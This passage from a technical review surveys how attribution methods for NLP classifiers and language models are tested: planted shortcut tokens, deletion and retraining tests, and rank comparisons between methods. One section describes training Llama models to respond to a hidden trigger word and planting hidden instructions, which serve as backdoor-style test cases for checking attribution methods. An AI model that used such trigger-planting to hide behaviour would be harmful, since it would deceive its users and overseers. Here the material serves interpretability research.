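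Developers need such experiments because scoring methods can disagree about the same word. Bastings and colleagues found that, in one film review, the gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected the classifier of associating certain names with a label could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

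### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues set out a six-step protocol:

1. Choose a type of shortcut.
2. Sample real texts, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and label each text as the shortcut dictates. Add these texts to the original training data, which makes it 20% larger, and build a test set made up entirely of such texts.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
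4. Check that the first model relies on the shortcut.
5. Score every token in the synthetic test texts with each attribution method.
6. Measure how close the shortcut tokens come to the top of each ranking.

They used three types of shortcut:

- **Single token.** The token "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens decide the label, but only if a third special token is also in the text.
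- **Ordered pair.** Both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

None of these tokens occurs in the original data, so no real text contradicts the rule. For the two shortcuts that need a pair of tokens, the team also inserted single tokens into some of the real texts without changing the labels. This taught the model that one token alone does not affect the label, and it made the synthetic texts stand out less.

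Step 4 consists of two checks. The model trained on mixed data should classify nearly every synthetic test text correctly, and its lowest accuracy on any dataset was 99.7%. The model trained on the original data should do no better than chance on the same texts, and it scored 50% every time. These results show that the rest of the text could not have produced the first model's accuracy. Bastings and colleagues also tried texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and the methods performed much the same. On ordinary texts, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the standard test results would not have noticed the shortcuts.

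The main measure is precision, the share of the shortcut tokens that a method ranks at the top (first place for a single token, the first two places for a pair). A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to read to find them all.

### Which methods found the planted words

The experiments used two classifiers. One was BERT, a transformer with 109 million parameters, and the other was an LSTM, an older recurrent network. The text came from three sources: single sentences from film reviews, full reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the range of precision across the three sources.

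| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
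| Integrated Gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The gradient norm reached 0.99 or more on seven of the nine BERT datasets. In the LSTM it stayed close to 0.5 on all six datasets with two-token shortcuts, which is what a method gets if it always finds one token and misses the other. By contrast, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision in BERT fell as low as 0.29. Even in the LSTM, it did worse on harder cases, scoring only 0.35 on the context shortcut in long reviews.

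Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let information bypass each layer. That would not explain why gradient times input, which uses the same gradients, did so badly. It possibly did so because BERT rescales each token's embedding to a standard size before the first layer. Doubling or halving an embedding before this step doesn't change the output, so the gradient there has almost no component along the embedding, and their product is close to zero however important the token is. If the experiments used the embeddings from before the rescaling, the ranking would have been mostly rounding error. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would have the same problem, because it scales each embedding down toward zero without changing its direction. Its precision did match that of gradient times input on all nine BERT datasets.

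Set-up details mattered about as much as the choice of method. Using the mean instead of the norm cut the gradient's precision in BERT from 0.99 to 0.41 on single tokens. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used the mean, found planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time. For Integrated Gradients, precision on single tokens in long reviews was 0.59 with a zero baseline, 0.99 with the mask token and 0.28 with the padding token. On toxic comments, explaining probabilities instead of logits reduced its precision from 0.69 to 0.27. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.

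LIME found 67% of the single tokens in toxic comments with 100 samples and 98% with 1,000. It also did better on most BERT datasets when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues explain this by the fact that BERT's training on the task included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. This supports the objection that a baseline is meaningful only if the model has been trained to handle it.

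Mean rank shows how far down the ranking a missed token falls, which precision does not measure. On the context shortcut in long reviews, LIME's precision in BERT was 0.77, but its mean rank was 97. If LIME always found at least one of the two tokens, it found both in 54% of the reviews, and in the other 46% the missing token ranked about 210th on average. That is close to the bottom for reviews of this length, where a signed ranking puts the most negative scores. The missing token may therefore have had a strong negative score, like "bad" in "not bad". Ranking by a norm avoids this kind of mistake because a norm has no sign. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

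### Models built to follow a rule

Researchers cannot be completely sure how a trained model applies a shortcut. To avoid this problem, Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of small LSTMs by hand. One task was to decide whether a string contained the letters of "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc" in order, but not necessarily side by side. Hao built two networks that solved it perfectly, one that counted letters and one that moved through a fixed set of states.

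The two networks classified every string identically, but their influence scores were very different. One test removed the highest-scoring letter, recalculated the scores and repeated this until no qualifying pair was left. With Integrated Gradients, this took removing an average of 47.5% of the string for the counting network, close to the best possible 42.7%. For the other network it took 94.9%, hardly better than the 96.1% for letters removed at random. In theory, Integrated Gradients gives equal scores to networks that compute the same function, but these two give the same output only on real strings, not on the blends of letters and zeros that the method uses to calculate its scores.

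Hao concluded that all five methods tested gave wrong scores somewhere, but some of these scores correctly measure something else. The string "aacb" qualifies because each "a" comes before the "b". Zeroing out one "a" leaves the other, so both score zero in the counting network, which is correct if the score measures the effect of removing a single letter. In the second network, a zero input happens to reset the memory, so zeroing out the "c" erases the two earlier letters and changes the answer. The "c" therefore gets a nonzero score, even though deleting it from the string would change nothing. That score accurately measures the effect of replacing the "c" with a zero input, which is a poor baseline for this network.

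Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested methods that score interactions between pairs of symbols. They trained small networks to 100% accuracy on invented languages, reasoning that only a network that had learned the true rule would be perfect. In one language, a string was valid if its first two symbols were the same, so that pair should have had the strongest interaction. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random, Archipelago scored 0.24 when it took replacement symbols from valid strings and 1.00 when it took them from invalid ones. Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 with valid strings and 0.31 with invalid ones. The rule and the network were the same throughout, so a low score may be due to the baseline (the source of the replacement symbols) as much as to the method.

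A baseline that works well for one model may work poorly for another. On a language of nested brackets, a Shapley-style interaction score did badly with a zero baseline (0.555) but perfectly with a baseline that swapped each bracket for one of the other type. Jumelet and Zuidema also tested RoBERTa, a larger model trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, by comparing the interactions with the grammatical links between words. The same score did best there with the zero baseline (0.746). Either the findings from the invented languages did not carry over, or RoBERTa relied less on grammatical links than expected, but it is unclear which because the rule RoBERTa uses is unknown.

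Known rules are still useful for catching outright faults. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built a network in which some inputs had no effect on the output. A popular software library's version of the method DeepLIFT gave those inputs large scores. The researchers traced the problem to a step the library applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error from 62.9 to zero. *Tracr* (2023), which presents a tool for compiling readable programs into transformer weights, recommends treating tests on such models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

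### Tests on generative models

Few tests on generative models have known influential words, and most of those use small models. Recent methods for larger models, such as those of Jantsch and colleagues and Pramanik and colleagues, have been tested mainly by altering or removing tokens, without a planted cause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did plant hidden instructions for Llama-3-8B, but their tests with these instructions mostly scored sentences rather than individual words.

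Lee and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and to answer normally otherwise. Both versions gave the planted reply every time the word appeared. The second was trained much more aggressively, which cut its accuracy on school maths problems to 8%, compared with about 50% for the first version and the original model. The measure is roughly the planted word's share of all the positive influence scores in the prompt.

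| Method | First version | Aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Leave-one-out ranked first for both versions and Integrated Gradients ranked last. Lee and colleagues suspect that Integrated Gradients did poorly because of its straight path. However, the design favours leave-one-out, which is the ideal method when a single word that appears only once decides the output.

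The low scores for the first version are harder to interpret. A 100% response rate shows that the whole word is enough to produce the reply, but not how the model behaves when part of the word is missing. The tokenizer may well split a word as rare as "Bumfuzzle" into several tokens. If the first version still gave the reply with any one of them removed, each token would correctly get a low leave-one-out score.

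In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural cue, actors' names. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. With names in 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the name from the negative reviews into positive reviews lowered accuracy on those positive reviews from 84% to 54%. In a test with rarer names, accuracy fell by four points even when 20% of the reviews with a given name had the opposite label.

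They then computed each method's AUROC, the probability that it scores the planted name above a random name in the same review, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. LIME and a new method, Head-based Token Attribution, both did better than Integrated Gradients. The new method, which takes its scores from attention heads that push strongly towards a label, separated the two kinds of name by the widest margin. The test favoured it, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 handled these names. Switching off the heads it selected reduced the drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that those heads carried the shortcut.

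Missing words are also a problem for influence scores. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used pairs of texts with a known difference to score features that a second network had extracted from GPT-2 Small's hidden states. The scores picked up inserted sentiment fairly well (AUROC 0.792) but were near chance for deletions (0.520). Word-level scores have a simpler form of this weakness, because a word absent from the text gets no score.

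### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the researchers knew which words to look for, but a developer checking a new model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

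The attribution methods highlighted the tag in models that relied on it, but they also highlighted it in normal models. On dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map of scores with an ideal map that marked only the tag. For Integrated Gradients, the similarity was 0.79 when the model relied on the tag and 0.77 when it did not. For plain gradients, it was 0.71 and 0.76, so the normal model's maps were the closer match. Some of the highlighting in normal models may reflect real but weak sensitivity, since a tag can shift a model's output without changing its answer. Even so, a highlight on the tag was nearly useless for telling the two models apart. The methods were unreliable for the blurred background even when the investigators knew about it.

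On images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a model for use. For the model with a planted cue, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with a gradient-based map, whether or not the participants had been warned about possible cues. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanations can be effective against unknown cues.

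The basic difficulty is at least as serious for text as for images, because a shortcut word can only get a score in a text that contains it. If a name occurs in 0.3% of reviews, someone who inspects 100 random reviews has about a one-in-four chance of seeing it at all. Adebayo and colleagues advise starting with a suspicion, collecting inputs that contain the suspected cue, and computing scores for the output it should favour. Because their own experiments produced false alarms, it also seems useful to replace the cue and see whether the output changes.

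### Planted words and natural causes

A planted token affects the output in an unusually simple way. It has no other meaning, the training data never contradict it, and it overrides everything else in the text. Naturally influential words are more like the actors' names, which shift a judgment that also depends on the rest of the review, and often many ordinary words each contribute a little. Tests with planted tokens also establish only which words should rank first. They don't provide correct scores for those words or a correct order for the others, so a method with perfect precision may still give misleading scores to the rest of the text.

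A method can identify the right words without revealing the rule the model follows. On the ordered-pair shortcut, a method gets a full score for ranking "#0" and "#1" in the top two places, but a reader would have to compare several texts to discover that their order in the text matters. Bastings and colleagues limited their protocol to rules about particular words partly for this reason, and doubted that anyone could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

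Some rules don't depend on particular words. Suppose a classifier labels every review of more than 200 words as negative. In a review of 201 words, removing any word changes the label, so leave-one-out gives all 201 words the same high score. In a review of 250 words, removing one word doesn't change the label, so every word scores zero. The scores are faithful in both cases, but they wouldn't lead a reader to suspect that the classifier was counting words.

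## Tests that delete the highest-scoring words

Planting a shortcut means training a new model, so it can't show whether the scores for an existing model are right. For ordinary models and text, researchers usually run a deletion test instead. They delete the words with the highest influence scores and measure how much the output changes, or keep only those words and check whether the output stays the same. The test doesn't require knowing the correct scores, which helps explain why papers that propose new methods, such as Jacobian Scopes and HETA, use it so often.

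### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, which presented a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top words alone)

Here p is the probability of the label that the model chose for the full text. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If the probability falls to 0.30 without the top words, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it is 0.85 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.05. Good scores should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In some tables, higher sufficiency is better, because *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reversed the difference.

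The analyst must also decide how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Other researchers plot the output as they delete words step by step, which gives a deletion curve, or as they start from nothing and add the top words back, which gives an insertion curve. The average drop along a deletion curve is called the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC.

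These are some of the ERASER results for a BERT-based classifier, with comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second:

| Scores from | Film reviews | Fact-checking | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Random numbers | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

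LIME had the best result on both measures for six of the seven datasets. On fact-checking, attention scores did little better than random numbers, and on sentence pairs, the words they ranked highest preserved the prediction less well than randomly chosen words. DeYoung and colleagues nevertheless said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

The test also uses only the order of the scores, so it ignores most of the information in them. For "not bad", leave-one-out and Shapley values give "bad" different signs, but both rank "not" first, so they get identical deletion curves. A good result on a deletion test therefore doesn't show whether the sizes and signs of the scores are right.

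### Text unlike the training data

The main objection to these tests is that deleting words produces text unlike anything the model saw in training. If the output then changes, it may be because an important word is missing or because the remaining text is strange.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed that models of the time could behave strangely on such text. Its method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word with the lowest score for as long as the prediction stays the same. One reading-comprehension model received a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When input reduction had cut the question to the word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. By the formula above, the sufficiency of "did" is −0.13, which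 counts as better than zero, the score for leaving the model's confidence unchanged.

The questions shrank to 2.3 words on average. People who saw the shortened questions scored 32 on a measure of answer accuracy, compared with 81 for people who saw the originals. When people had to choose between a shortened question and one with words removed at random, they split almost evenly.

The model may really have ignored most of the question and guessed from the paragraph, in which case the test uncovered a true fault. In another example, the gradient gave "Broncos" the lowest score in a question about where the Broncos practised, and the model kept its answer without the word. Feng and colleagues accepted that the low score was right and the model was at fault. But they attributed most of the behaviour to overconfidence, since nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to be unsure about nonsense.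 After they trained the models to be uncertain about shortened inputs, the average shortened question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same (77.4% before, 78.0% after). This supports their explanation, because the model could evidently do the task without being confident about fragments.

Tests that delete the highest-scoring words have a similar problem. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) replaced the top words of a positive film review one at a time with a marker for unknown words. The classifier initially gave the excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99% probability of being positive. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability to 72%, but masking two more words raised it to 95%. The classifier apparently treats a row of markers as weak evidence that a review is positive. This lowers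 the score of a ranking that correctly puts "beautiful" first, because the score is the average drop in probability and the later steps reduce that average.

Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with an improved training procedure, as detectors of toxic Wikipedia comments. They masked words in order of their Integrated Gradients scores until the label changed, and defined fidelity as 1 minus the average share of tokens masked. The two models were about equally accurate, but fidelity was 0.304 for BERT and 0.118 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's label never changed on 86% of the comments, however many words were masked, compared with 9% for BERT. These comments count as zero, and leaving them out reverses the comparison, since fidelity then works out to about 0.84 for RoBERTa and 0.33 for BERT.

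Most of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment can hardly make it toxic, so RoBERTa's unchanged labels were arguably correct. Crothers and colleagues point out that masking words until the label changes is much like an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for a small edit that fools a model without changing the right answer. One news classifier labelled a story about a recall vote in Venezuela as world news, but switched to business news when "vote" was either changed to "election" or masked. A high score for "vote" is accurate, because the classifier does depend on the word. But if deletion tests reward this kind of fragility, a better result doesn't show that the more fragile model is easier to explain.

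### Judging deletion by deletion

Some attribution methods already measure what the test measures. If the test deletes one word, leave-one-out always gets the best possible result, because it has tried every single-word deletion and ranked the word that caused the largest drop first. For longer deletions, one can search directly for the order of words that gets the best test result. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) describes such a search, which keeps several promising orders at each step and extends them. A thorough enough search is guaranteed to do well on the test, so its success isn't independent evidence that the scores are faithful.

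LIME's lead in the ERASER results is less impressive because LIME fits its scores to the results of random deletions. The gradient and attention scores in the same comparison came from a single run on the intact text.

How much the circularity matters depends on what the scores are for. AT2, for example, is meant to use attention to predict the effects of removing words without actually removing them, so a deletion test checks its predictions. The circularity becomes a problem when someone uses a better deletion result to claim that one method is more faithful in general, including for questions about how to share credit.

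### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a new model on the altered inputs so that they would no longer be unfamiliar to it. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-scoring parts of every training and test example, trains a fresh model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls. In their tests on photographs, replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut the original classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained classifier still reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop was therefore due to the unfamiliar images and not to a loss of information. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were no better than random rankings at finding the informative pixels.

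ROAR can make a correct score look wrong when several words in a text carry the same information. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model might rely only on "great". If "great" is removed, a retrained model can learn to use "liked", so accuracy stays high even though the score for "great" was right. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recalculated the scores with each retrained model before masking more words, so that "liked" would be masked next. This changed some results. On hospital notes about diabetes, for example, gradients looked faithful only when the scores were recalculated.

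They applied this version to an LSTM and to RoBERTa on eight datasets, and no method was consistently best. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and the extra computation was rarely worthwhile.

A more basic limitation of ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, is that the retrained model is not the model that produced the scores. The test measures whether words carry information that some model could use. For example, if other header words predict the label as well as "Posting" and "Host" do, a newsgroup classifier retrained without those two will lose little accuracy, even though the original classifier relied on them. Retraining also lets the model learn from the masks themselves. The scores that decide which words to mask depend on the label, so the pattern of masks can reveal the label, which is one of the objections Madsen, Reddy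 and Chandar list. For image scores, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry the map of scores is.

### Fluent replacements for generative models

Retraining a large generative model for every deletion level would be far too expensive. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, keep the model as it is and make the altered text fluent. A second language model, the editor, learns to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The test then has four steps:

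1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps with text that suits the label the model considered second most likely.
3. Run the model on the result.
4. If its label hasn't changed, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The method whose scores lead to a changed label with the least masking counts as the most faithful.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a generative model with two billion parameters: one with extra training on the classification task and one general instruction-following model. They counted an altered text as out of distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original texts. For the instruction-following model, replacing the top words with a mask or unknown-word token put 93% to 99.8% of film-review sentences out of distribution. Deleting the words did the same to 20% to 81% of the sentences,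 depending on the attribution method, compared with 1% to 11% for the editors' versions.

For the specially trained version, nearly every altered text passed as normal, even those full of mask tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret this as resilience. But the extra training may also have made the model worse at distinguishing normal text from altered text, and they cite evidence that such training weakens a model's general language ability. If so, the low figures don't show that deletion is safe for that model.

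The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked with one of the three editors. Lower percentages are better. Texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

| Method | Specially trained, short reviews | Specially trained, long reviews | Instruction-following, short reviews | Instruction-following, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 41.4 | 42.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 40.8 | 43.1 |
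| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 45.4 |

For the specially trained model, gradient norms and leave-one-out clearly beat random rankings. For the instruction-following model, no method beat random by more than about four points on these reviews, and no method did so consistently on news topics. Integrated Gradients was unlikely to do well here because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, far fewer than the method usually needs.

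Fluent replacement changes what the test measures, because an editor that puts "dreadful" into a gap adds evidence for the new label as well as removing evidence for the old one. The best word to mask may therefore be one in a position where a strong new word fits, whether or not the original word mattered. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit the model's shortcuts.

### Making the results comparable

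Even perfect scores get different deletion results on different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two models that simply add up four inputs. In model A the inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and in model B they contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both outputs are 1, and in both cases the correct scores are just the contributions. Deleting the inputs from the highest score down lowers the output by these amounts:

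| Inputs deleted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (AOPC) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Model B gets the better result only because it depends on fewer inputs. Interactions between words also affect the result. If either of two words is enough to produce the output, every ranking scores poorly at first, because deleting only one of them changes nothing.

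The differences are large in real classifiers. On short restaurant and business reviews, the best average drop that any ranking could achieve was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a result of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared such results across models without allowing for these differences. They propose rescaling each result so that 0 is the worst that any order of deletion could achieve on that text and 1 is the best. Finding these limits exactly requires checking every order, and 12 words have 479 million orders, so for longer texts they use a search like the one that optimises the test directly.

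Rescaling often changed which models looked most faithful. On news topics, the rankings of models by comprehensiveness before and after rescaling had a Kendall's τ of only 0.25. Models still differed after rescaling, though. For DecompX, the best of eight attribution methods, rescaled comprehensiveness on long reviews was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa fits the methods' assumptions less well. The toxicity results suggest that RoBERTa could instead be responding differently to masks, and rescaling can't show which explanation is right.

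Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct a different imbalance, one between methods applied to the same model. They start from an existing test that treats each score as a probability, so a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text. The test then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Methods that give high scores to everything keep more of the text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. In the version of the test that keeps high-scoring words, random scores did better than every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words.

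To fix this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to some power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of a two-word text on average. Taking square roots gives 0.9 and 0.5, which keep 70%. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

With this correction, random scores dropped to last place in the keeping test for both Llama and Mistral-7B. No method was clearly best. In the version that removes high-scoring words, Grad-ELLM had the highest average for both models, but its lead for Llama came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.55 for Grad-ELLM and 0.57 for both attention and Value Zeroing, a removal method. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM should use for each dataset and model by running the same kind of test, an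 advantage the other methods didn't have. On short film reviews with Mistral, random scores beat every method.

Most methods began to beat random scores only when the test kept or removed at least half the text. Huang and Chan say it's unclear whether the models need more context or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Either way, these results give little support for relying on a short list of the highest-scoring words, which is what people usually look at.

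### Training models on masked text

Another fix is to train the model on masked text before computing any scores. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal argued that altered inputs should resemble the training data, and trained models on inputs with a fixed number of masked tokens. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar extended this to any number. While training RoBERTa as a classifier, they left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. They then tested statistically whether the masked texts in the deletion test produced unusual internal states.

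Unlike ROAR, this procedure tests the same model that people will use. Across 16 datasets, methods that mask words were consistently more faithful than on ordinary models, and they generally beat gradient methods. The improvement over ordinary models is good evidence that unfamiliar masks had been distorting the scores. The advantage over gradient methods is weaker evidence, because the test also masks words and so is still circular.

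In their 2026 work on interpretable language models, Madsen and colleagues apply the idea to Steerling-8B, a generative model with eight billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked tokens. Every token in a training text has the same probability of being masked, and that probability ranges from 0 to 1 across texts, so training covers every level of deletion. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the approach isn't limited to toy models.

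Random masks, however, rarely remove exactly the words that matter most and leave everything else, as a deletion test does. A model trained to restore missing words may also treat a mask as a hidden word rather than an absent one. A word that the model can guess from the context will then look unimportant even if the output depends on it, as happens with scores that average over every possible replacement. Training with masks also can't help anyone who wants to test a model trained in the ordinary way.

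### Rankings that survive a change of test

Edin and colleagues found that rescaling largely preserved the ranking of attribution methods within one model, with Kendall's τ between 0.81 and 0.99. This agreement is mostly a result of how rescaling is calculated. The best and worst possible results for a text are the same for every method, so rescaling can't change the order of the methods on that text. The order can change only when results are averaged over many texts. Researchers can therefore skip the rescaling when they compare methods on one model, but the agreement isn't evidence that the ranking is right.

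A harder test is to change how the words are removed. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the methods using seven ways of removing words: three editors, deletion, two replacement tokens and blocked attention. All seven gave similar rankings for the specially trained Gemma. For the instruction-following Gemma, the three editors agreed with each other, but the other four gave rankings that correlated poorly. The editors' agreement may be partly due to their shared training, but the disagreement among the other four is a serious problem for published results on instruction-following models that rely on one kind of deletion.

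Inserting words instead of deleting them also changes which method scores best. Huang and Chan computed deletion and insertion curves for the same scores and counted how often the label changed. With Llama, Value Zeroing had the best average for deletion and DeepLIFT for insertion. With Mistral, attention was best for deletion and the plain gradient for insertion. On long film reviews with Llama, the plain gradient did slightly worse than random on deletion (0.168 against 0.177, where higher is better) but clearly better on insertion (0.136 against 0.172, where lower is better). Someone who ran only the deletion test would have discarded a ranking that does contain information about the model.

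The ranking of methods is most stable for models trained on one classification task. Among these models, the gradient norm did well with fluent replacements in Gemma. It also found nearly all the planted single tokens in BERT, in a test that deletes no words and so avoids the faults of deletion tests. However, leave-one-out did as well as the gradient norm or better on news topics. For instruction-following models, no method has done comparably well across tests.

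## Comparisons between methods, settings and the model's own account

Deletion tests have not settled which scores to trust, but researchers can still score the same input twice, changing one thing between runs, and compare the results. They may change the attribution method or the exact question it is used to answer. They can also compare computed scores with the model's own account of which words were important.

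### Rank correlation and top-k overlap

Different methods produce scores in different units, so most comparisons use only the order of the words. Kendall's τ counts pairs. For each pair of words, two methods either agree or disagree about which word ranks higher:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau between two methods' word rankings is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. Spearman's correlation has the same range and depends on how many places each word moves between the rankings. Top-k overlap is the share of one method's k highest-ranked words that are also in the other method's top k.

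These measures can give very different results for the same scores. In the LIME and gradient columns for the film review about the nap, there are 21 pairs of tokens. When the tokens are ranked from most positive to most negative, the two methods order 9 pairs the same way and 12 differently, so τ is −0.14. When they are ranked by size regardless of sign, the methods agree on 18 pairs and τ is 0.71. Both methods have the same top three tokens by size ("movie", the second "great" and "nap"), so the overlap is 100%, even though LIME gives two of them negative scores and the gradient gives all three positive scores.

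### How much methods disagree

Jain and Wallace had treated low correlations with other methods as evidence against attention. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues tested whether other methods agreed with each other. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, two approximations of SHAP, and DeepLIFT, which scores words by how far a network's internal values differ from their values on a baseline. The average τ was 0.43 for a BiLSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. On sentences from film reviews, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT correlated at 0.87 in the BiLSTM and 0.05 in DistilBERT.

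These averages leave out comparisons between a method and the SHAP approximation based on it. For example, Grad-SHAP is based on Integrated Gradients, and across the five datasets the two correlated at 0.65 to 0.97 in the BiLSTM but only 0.39 to 0.55 in DistilBERT. Such similar calculations should produce nearly the same ranking, so some of the disagreement in DistilBERT is probably due to estimation error or small differences in set-up rather than different ideas of what influence means.

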